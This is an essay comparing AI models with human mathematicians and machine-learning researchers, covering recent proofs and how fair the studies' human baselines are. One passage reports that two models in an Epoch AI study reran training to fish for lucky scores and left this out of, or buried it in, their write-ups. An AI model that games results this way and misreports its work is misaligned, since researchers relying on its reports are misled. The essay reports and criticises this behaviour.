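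He doesn't attach numbers to these, but some invented ones show how quickly the conditions shrink the field. Suppose 1,000 able mathematicians spend serious time on the problem. If 10 percent of them try to disprove it, 5 percent of those extend the grid, and 10 percent of those know the theory, the expected number of people who succeed is:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5

The chance that at least one of the 1,000 succeeds is about 39 percent. Eighty years of failure would then be unsurprising, even though every step was within human ability. But the result depends heavily on the shares:

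| Try to disprove it | Extend the grid | Know the theory | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 4 | 98% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 0.06 | 6% |
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 2.5 | 92% |

The last row's assumption about knowledge may be the most realistic, because the people who think of number fields are mostly those who already know about them. If so, Bloom's four conditions don't fully explain the failure, and the remaining step must have been hard even for someone who met them all.

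Two of the mathematicians explain why the problem was hard. Sawin points out that the natural way to extend the grid is to choose one new field and take more and more points from it. This gives the bound Erdős already had, whichever field one chooses. A mathematician who tried a few fields would see no improvement and have no reason to think that a sequence of fields might help.

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, had looked for a counterexample. At the suggestion of the mathematician Boris Alexeev, he considered a changing family of fields whose degree stayed within a limit. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but found the idea "very scary" because such constructions are hard to picture and often fail. There were too many choices, such as how large the primes should be and how many of them should split. He worked on the problem only briefly and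 made no progress.

Tsimerman is a better test of Patel's conditional than the students with the fortress story, since he knew both fields, was looking for the connection and thought of the right general direction. He still didn't find the proof. This fits Amodei's 2023 guess that a discovery takes a good deal of skill as well as a connection. The disproof was an easy connection only in that it needed no new theory.

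Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist at Harvard, puts more of the blame on a lack of attention. She believes that if someone had assembled the experts who wrote the remarks and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. Her claim can't be tested now, and people who have just read a solution tend to underestimate how hard it was to find. Even so, at least three of Bloom's conditions concern what people chose to work on, and a company that runs a model on a list of problems makes that choice with little effort.

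The model also worked differently from most people. Arul Shankar, who read its recorded reasoning, says it spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the right one. Bloom credits it with patience and wide technical knowledge. This is close to the search by heuristics that Alexander described to Patel, except that the model seems to have been less deterred by what the experts believed.

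### Measuring difficulty in hints

W. T. Gowers, a Fields medallist who leads a group at Cambridge that works on automatic theorem proving, suggests a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. One asks for the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. If the hints amount to k yes-or-no choices and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly:

2^k + t

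An expert without the hints might have to try all 2^k combinations of k choices. Ten choices give 1,024 combinations and 20 give about a million, so the difficulty rises quickly with the length of the hints.

Gowers proposes three hints for the unit distance problem, the last of which came from Sawin:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalize it.
3. Try a sequence of number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes bounded.

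Gowers argues that the first hint should count for more than the single yes-or-no choice it appears to be, because it is surprising. He had thought a little about the problem, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. The standard measure of surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the expert gave the idea beforehand. If experts had given a counterexample a 10 percent chance, the first hint would count as 3.3 yes-or-no choices.

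Bloom's conditions and Gowers's measure then lead to nearly the same calculation. In the invented example, 10 percent of mathematicians try to disprove the conjecture and 5 percent of those extend the grid, so one in 200 does both. That equals a hint of about 7.6 two-way choices. The hint doesn't include the theory, because Gowers assumes the expert already knows it.

Gowers thinks the full set of hints is fairly short. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related Erdős problem, about the number of different distances among n points, would need a much longer set because it introduced several surprising ideas. He had at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could more easily imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

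Gowers says he is speculating, and the measure is impractical for famous problems. Finding out how many hints an expert needs requires experts who haven't seen the answer, and none are left once the solution is public. But researchers could try this with less famous results. Comparing hints would be fairer than counting solutions, because people and models would get the same hints.

People have also solved well-known problems with short arguments that everyone else missed. Daniel Litt, another contributor to the remarks, mentions Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. He thinks such cases have been fairly rare but suspects many more are about to turn up. Specialists may miss these solutions, he suggests, because they have settled on a wrong belief about the answer or because the solution depends on a field they don't know.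 The unit distance problem had both obstacles.

### A wrong turn within one field

Erdős problem 1196 had only the first kind of obstacle. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. In 1968 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every member a of such a set is very large, the sum of 1/(a log a) can't be much more than 1. The number theorist Jared Lichtman had lowered the proven limit to about 1.4. In April 2026 Liam Price, who had worked with Barreto on other Erdős problems, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which proved the conjecture.

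The proof uses a random walk that repeatedly divides a number by a prime or a prime power. From 12, for example, the walk goes to 6 or 3 with a probability of 28 percent each, and to 4 with a probability of 44 percent. These probabilities come from a standard formula in the study of primes, which splits log 12 into log 2 + log 2 + log 3. Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. If the walk starts high enough, its chance of visiting a given large number n is about 1/(n log n). The chances for the whole set therefore add up to at most about 1.

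Specialists in primitive sets knew the formula but had followed a different approach, dating from a 1935 paper by Erdős. Tao told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem had collectively taken a slightly wrong turn at the first step. The model didn't connect distant fields, so broad knowledge probably helped it less than not having learned to treat the usual approach as the only one.

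### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It says where the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude.

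Alpöge guided this work much more than anyone guided the unit distance disproof. By his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and led Claude to the matching situation for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis long ago for function fields, number systems in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on something like differentiation, which isn't possible with whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced it with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed applying about √X of them in a row to study the primes up to X, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected the proposal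 to astonish other mathematicians and said there were tens of similar moments.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He also points out that the work depended on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over many years. He is right that nobody got this proof by typing in a single request. But that does not settle whether a model could have found it without Alpöge, which could only have been tested by letting one try.

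The timing suggests that the model saved a great deal of work. Marcus describes a collaboration over months, but the timeline that Mowshowitz summarizes covers less than six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with OpenAI's announcement of a result that Alpöge built on, so the starting point was partly the work of another company's model. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that AI had also proved a weaker form of the hypothesis by mid-October, and that human experts had already worked through that proof.

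The proof combines many parts of number theory and uses little from outside it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into three stages. The first uses theta lifts and other tools to put a one-sided bound on certain sums over primes. The second uses classical analysis to show that this bound rules out zeros on one side of a line, and the third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule them out on the other. Tao's first impression, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was that the argument drew on the full power of arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a set of links between number theory and the study of symmetry.

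In March, Tao told Patel that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). We can't yet tell how much of either this proof contains, because nobody has written a complete version that people can read. The original is about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page guide that reduces the result to 13 hypotheses but doesn't prove them outright. He has also checked a Lean proof shortened to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, so a readable version may come soon.

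A human attempt also happens to be available for comparison. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, released a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had used no AI (*Hurried Announcement*, 2026). Vakil's Stanford colleague Brian Conrad had been studying the draft for months. It was 940 pages long and had taken about 12 years, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026).

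About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The main theorem and its proof were still missing from the draft, and Masullo said he had planned to spend another year on revisions. The comparison of 12 years with six weeks is therefore between an unfinished proof and a finished one, and it leaves out the years Alpöge had spent preparing for the problem.

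### Three more results from the autumn

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which one sets each of n variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Researchers had found methods that take about 1.31^n, and the hypothesis was that the base could never get down to 1. OpenAI released an AI-written refutation on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that Claude had found the core of another refutation ten days earlier with no human input.

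The result is a better algorithm for a central problem in theoretical computer science, so it goes deeper into one field. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which suggests specialists could have understood the idea much earlier if someone had shown it to them. As with the unit distance problem, most experts believed the opposite of the truth, and many had built their own results on that belief.

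VP versus VNP is about two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but nobody knew a fast way to calculate the permanent. Since the late 1970s, complexity theorists had tried to prove that no fast method exists that uses only additions and multiplications. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes the AI-written proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November. The question already involves both algebra and complexity theory, so combining them isn't a distant connection.

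The invariant subspace problem is whether every well-behaved operation on a Hilbert space, a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space, keeps some smaller part of that space within itself. On 2 December Anthropic released a five-page paper by Claude that constructs an operation with no such part except the trivial ones. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that a model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it.

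This result also goes deeper into a single field. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built counterexamples for other infinite-dimensional spaces by the 1980s, so the model extended a known kind of construction to a harder case, Hilbert spaces. In 2023 Enflo had argued that every such operation on a Hilbert space does have an invariant part, so expert opinion was again a poor guide to where to look.

None of the four autumn results connects distant fields as clearly as the unit distance disproof did. They are much stronger evidence that models can solve hard problems than that models notice links between distant literatures. They also weaken the comfort Gowers took in May, because only two of them are constructions that overturn a general claim, as the unit distance result was, and the other two are proofs. Gowers had expected something like this, predicting that AI would soon solve many problems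 that would not look easy even in hindsight.

### Problems chosen because people had failed

These results can't give an overall rate of discovery for models or people, because the problems that people could solve are no longer open. Suppose people have solved 900 of 1,000 hard problems. One model could solve 280 of those 900 from scratch, another could solve 880, and both could solve the same 20 of the remaining 100. The two models would have identical records on open problems, although the first could solve 30 percent of the whole set and the second 90 percent, the same share that people had solved.

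Selection also favours the models. Wood notes that considering the unit distance disproof alone leaves out all the times that AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. The sweeps that do count failures mostly cover less famous problems.

The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who said that people could reasonably ask whether AI had been solving the famous problems that happened to be easier for it. The Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named it in advance as the test. Forecasters hadn't thought it was easy either. Williams reports that a panel with strong forecasting records had given only a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems by the end of the year.

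The seven Millennium Prize Problems are the closest thing to a fixed list of famous questions. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. People working without AI have solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in papers he posted in 2002 and 2003. Models solved at least two in the autumn of 2026, counting a problem about fluid flow that OpenAI solved in September and the Riemann hypothesis, which took a mathematician's guidance. That is a much faster pace, but seven problems are a small sample.

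## Machine-learning researchers and models on the same research questions

In machine learning, experimenters can write new questions, give the same ones to researchers and models, and count the failures on both sides. This can give people a fair score, which isn't possible with a list of open problems. Several groups have tried something like this since 2024, but most gave researchers and models different amounts of time or different chances to discard bad work.

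### Research ideas that nobody had tried

The earliest large study covered only the first step of a project, coming up with an idea. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing. Each wrote one proposal on one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. They had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each earned $300, and the five best ideas won a $1,000 bonus. A program based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics.

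A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide where they came from, and 79 experts reviewed them blind, scoring each from 1 to 10. In total, 104 researchers took part, 24 of them as both writers and reviewers. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The researchers' ideas scored slightly higher for feasibility, 6.61 against 6.34, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

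The program had much more opportunity to select its best work than the researchers did. It wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and submitted the ones it ranked highest. Each researcher submitted a single idea, and 37 of the 49 thought of it on the spot. On average, the researchers placed their submissions in the top 43 percent of their own past ideas.

The human researchers' choice of which ideas to submit could account for most of the model's lead in novelty. An idea at the top 10 percent mark is about 1.1 standard deviations better than one at the top 43 percent mark. The novelty scores of the 49 human ideas had a standard deviation of 1.26, so submitting a top-10-percent idea might have added up to 1.4 points, more than the model's lead of 0.8. The true gain would probably be smaller, perhaps half as much, because much of the spread came from disagreement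 among reviewers. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas were among the best or worst only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

A proposal that sounds new may still fail when someone tries it, as many candidates from the literature-search programs would have. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) therefore had 43 experts carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the model's. The experts chose a topic, received an idea at random without knowing who had written it, and spent an average of 103 hours on experiments and a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results blind.

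| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Model's ideas before | Model's ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the researchers' ideas on all four measures, and the model's ideas lost their lead. They also ended with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 projects those final differences could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish whether the model's ideas were worse.

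Some of the fall may come from which ideas the experts happened to carry out. The model's ideas led by about 0.4 points on expected effectiveness in the first study, and by 1.2 points among the 43 ideas in the second study before anyone began work. An unusually large lead tends to shrink when measured again. But a return to the first study's lead would still have left the model's ideas ahead, and they ended up 0.7 points behind.

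Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, so these scores are out of date. But the design is still unusually fair, because people carried out both sets of ideas and reviewers gave the code for each set equal quality ratings.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether newer models could take a project from idea to result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a technique for post-training, the stage at which developers improve a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Owen and Bye compared the results with a technique that people had published in January 2026, which neither model had seen.

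*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced that technique, known as SDPO. A model learning to program usually gets a single score for each attempt, such as pass or fail. SDPO also uses feedback like error messages. The model processes its attempt again with the error message included, then trains itself towards what it would have written with that message available from the start.

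GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on graphics processors, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. They had to beat a strong existing method, and Epoch AI measured how much of SDPO's improvement they achieved:

share of the gain = (new method − existing method) / (SDPO − existing method)

Sol's method appeared to achieve 35 percent, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out gains that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even the 15 percent seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

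Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (checkpoints are saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch AI finished its study. Their training text probably included the SDPO paper, and both models showed signs of remembering its details. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO, and it searched the starting code for the name. Its score therefore can't show whether it could have invented the method. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

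Neither of them matched the original paper's result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. These models already had the idea Patel asks for in the puzzle, but still could not get its full benefit.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Another way to keep models from remembering the answer is to use unpublished research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from.

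An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for graphics processors to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers from 1 to 6, as they would for a conference. They gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, including hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were good, and the authors recognized them as similar to their own early ideas. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. On the second question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that none could work. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

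To check whether the software around the model had caused the failure, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. The model spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and failed in much the same way. They couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. That restriction may also have weakened Fable 5's performance in Epoch AI's test.

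The graders knew that a machine had written the papers and had already settled on their own answers, so they may have been harsh. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Still, scores of 1 and 2 are far below the borderline.

A larger problem is that the original authors had worked for months and used far more computing. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time wouldn't have helped agents that left their budgets unspent. This is a good defence of their conclusion about the agents, but it doesn't show how other researchers would have done in six days. The nearest human comparison is Si and colleagues' second study, in which experts spent about 103 hours on an assigned idea. Their papers averaged below 4 out of 10 overall. The scores aren't directly comparable because the scales and tasks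 differ, but experts also produce weak papers when they have to work quickly on an unfamiliar idea.

### How many researchers would have matched SDPO?

SDPO became Epoch AI's yardstick because it had worked. Other researchers have surely tried to improve post-training and gained little or nothing, and most such failures go unpublished. A fair human baseline would be the share of qualified teams that could match SDPO with the same starting code, the same 3,000 hours of computing and no knowledge of the method. No published study appears to have measured this share.

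The table uses invented shares to show why it matters, and assumes that the models are exactly as good as a typical team. The last column gives the number of failures in a row that would have less than a 5 percent chance under that assumption.

| Share of teams that would match SDPO | Chance that two equally good models both fail | Failures in a row needed to show that models are worse |
|---|---|---|
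| 50% | 25% | 5 |
| 20% | 64% | 14 |
| 5% | 90% | 59 |
| 1% | 98% | 299 |

If one team in 20 would have matched SDPO, we should expect two failures from models as good as those teams. Sol's 15 percent could be above the human median, since many attempts at a new training method probably produce no gain.

The failures in which the model remembered SDPO or had been given it are stronger evidence of a weakness. Most qualified teams could presumably get a published method to work, so the human success rate on that task should be high. The misleading write-ups are a fault whatever that rate is.

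*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares agents with an even more selective group, 152 papers that ICLR, another leading conference, chose for oral presentation. In 456 attempts, the agents often failed to make the same key decisions as the human researchers. But two human teams with the same background would also make different decisions, and a different decision isn't necessarily worse. The result would be more informative alongside a count of how often one human team makes the same choices as another.

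PostTrainBench tests how well agents can post-train small language models. *ImportAI 449* reports that the best agent in early 2026 scored 23.2 percent, while human teams had reached 51.1 percent with the same starting models. The starting models scored 7.5 percent, so the agent's improvement was about 36 percent of the human teams' improvement. However, the comparison is uneven because the human scores came from the laboratories that had built the models, and their teams worked under ordinary company conditions, without the agents' fixed time limit.

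### A weak human baseline

A comparison can also favour the models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave people and agents at Anthropic the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's unreliable answers. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

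Two of the paper's authors spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the two people were only tuning four methods from earlier papers, while the agents could try anything. The agents also worked for 800 hours in total, compared with 112 for the two people if they worked eight hours a day.

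The humans also helped the agents by giving each one a different direction to explore. Without this, the agents soon settled on a few similar approaches and scored lower. Some of the agents' gains may have been specific to the test. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods in Anthropic's production system, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been noise.

Epoch AI compared its models with a human success that many other teams may have failed to match, and Wen and colleagues compared theirs with one week of work by two people. Neither study shows where the models would rank among a group of researchers with the same instructions and resources.

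Some earlier tests gave people and agents the same tasks under time limits. According to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents from around early 2025 did better than human experts when both had little time and worse when both had a lot, so the result depended on the time limit the experimenters chose. In another test from that period, which involved replicating published papers, the best agent scored 27 percent and a group of people scored 41 percent.

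### What a sound baseline needs

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, but its rules for human baselines would suit any field. Under these rules, developers should state how many people took part, how qualified they were and how they joined the study. They should also describe the conditions and resources people had, and any differences between the human test and the model's. If there is no human comparison, they should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the whole standard and found that many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

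The human side of each machine-learning study looks like this:

| Study | People behind the human result | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, ideas | 49 researchers, one idea each | 5.5 hours on average | $300, plus possible bonus |
| Si and colleagues, projects | 43 researchers, carrying out both sides' ideas | 103 hours on average | $20 an hour plus $600 |
| Owen and Bye | The team behind one successful paper | Their own project | Their ordinary jobs |
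| Kirgis and colleagues | The teams behind two conference submissions | Months | Their ordinary jobs |
| Wen and colleagues | Two of the paper's authors | Seven days | Their ordinary jobs |

Only the studies by Si and colleagues recruited a group of outside researchers, and even there pay may have affected the results. The researchers earned $20 an hour plus $600, or about $26 an hour for 103 hours of work. They could also develop their projects into their own papers, which gave them another reason to do well. In a study of software developers, METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour and believes this changed who took part.

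More recently, METR also found that a growing number of developers refuse to join a study if they might have to work without AI. Those who still agree may be the ones who gain least from AI, which would bias the sample. Unaided researchers will therefore be harder to recruit for a baseline each year.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closer to the right design. It randomly assigned people to one of two models and gave everyone eight working hours to speed up the same training program. Those who used Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone had help from a model, so the pilot can't show what people achieve alone, but the same design could include a group without AI.

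The organizers of a test like Epoch AI's would also need to choose the questions before anyone knew whether they had good answers. They could pick projects that researchers were about to start, give the same questions to other teams and to models, and count the original researchers' failures along with everyone else's.

Such an experiment would cost $288,000 in wages if 30 researchers worked full time for four weeks at $60 an hour. Giving each of them 3,000 hours of computing, at an assumed $2 an hour, would add $180,000. Even then, if the true success rate were one in 20, there would be about a one-in-five chance that none of the 30 succeeded.
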